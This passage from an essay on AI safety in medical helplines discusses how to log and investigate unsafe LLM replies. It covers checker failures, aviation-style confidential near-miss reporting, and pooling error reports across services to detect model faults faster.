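- the instructions, settings and retrieved documents, each with its version
- the model identifier that the provider returned
- the raw reply, before any check
- the checker's version and verdict, and any handover
- what appeared on the caller's screen, and when
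- what happened to the caller afterwards, if the helpline can find out

Xu and Wu published every response they collected so that others could rescore them without querying models that may have changed. A helpline can't publish its callers' medical details, but it can keep them securely for its own investigators and an assessor. It must balance this against privacy law, which limits how long it may hold such records. Six months may be too short if complaints arrive late.

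Investigators should first protect other callers, for example by sending every message that mentions pressure or weight on the body to a nurse. They can then replay the conversation a hundred times, changing one thing at a time, such as the guideline's edition. They should also search the logs for similar messages. If 40 callers used such a phrase and three of them were also told to stay at home, the helpline needs to contact those three immediately. Investigators should then find out why the checker let the reply through, since repairing only the LLM would leave the checker's weakness in place. Finally, they should add the message and its variants to the list of past failures.

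### What aviation's reporting systems offer

On the helpline's assumptions, nine in ten misses cause no serious harm, and an organisation that investigates only injuries will learn nothing from them. Aviation addresses the same problem by protecting people who report near misses. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the American aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others describe what went wrong, and NASA removes their names. The regulator generally doesn't penalise an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes, so the system is not entirely "no-blame".

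A nurse who nearly approved bad advice, or an engineer who installed an edit without running the tests, knows things that aren't in any log. If the helpline disciplines them for admitting it, the next person will probably keep quiet. Staff should report to someone other than their manager, just as pilots report to NASA rather than the regulator. These reports can't be used to measure a failure rate, because people report only what they notice and choose to mention. Callers who were wrongly reassured and recovered will seldom know there was anything to report.

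Error reports would be more useful if services shared them. According to RAPS, members of an FDA advisory committee suggested a central database of errors, along with regular review of chat transcripts and error reports to the manufacturer. 24x7 reports that the American Hospital Association has asked the FDA to adapt its existing harm-reporting system to capture problems specific to AI, such as unstable algorithms.

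If ten helplines of the same size used the same model and pooled their reviews, a fault in the model that raised all their miss rates to 2% would show up after 1.3 weeks of random 5% review instead of 13. Pooling wouldn't help with a fault in one helpline's own instructions. Companies facing lawsuits may also hesitate to describe their failures to competitors, so a shared database would probably need legal protection like that given to pilots.
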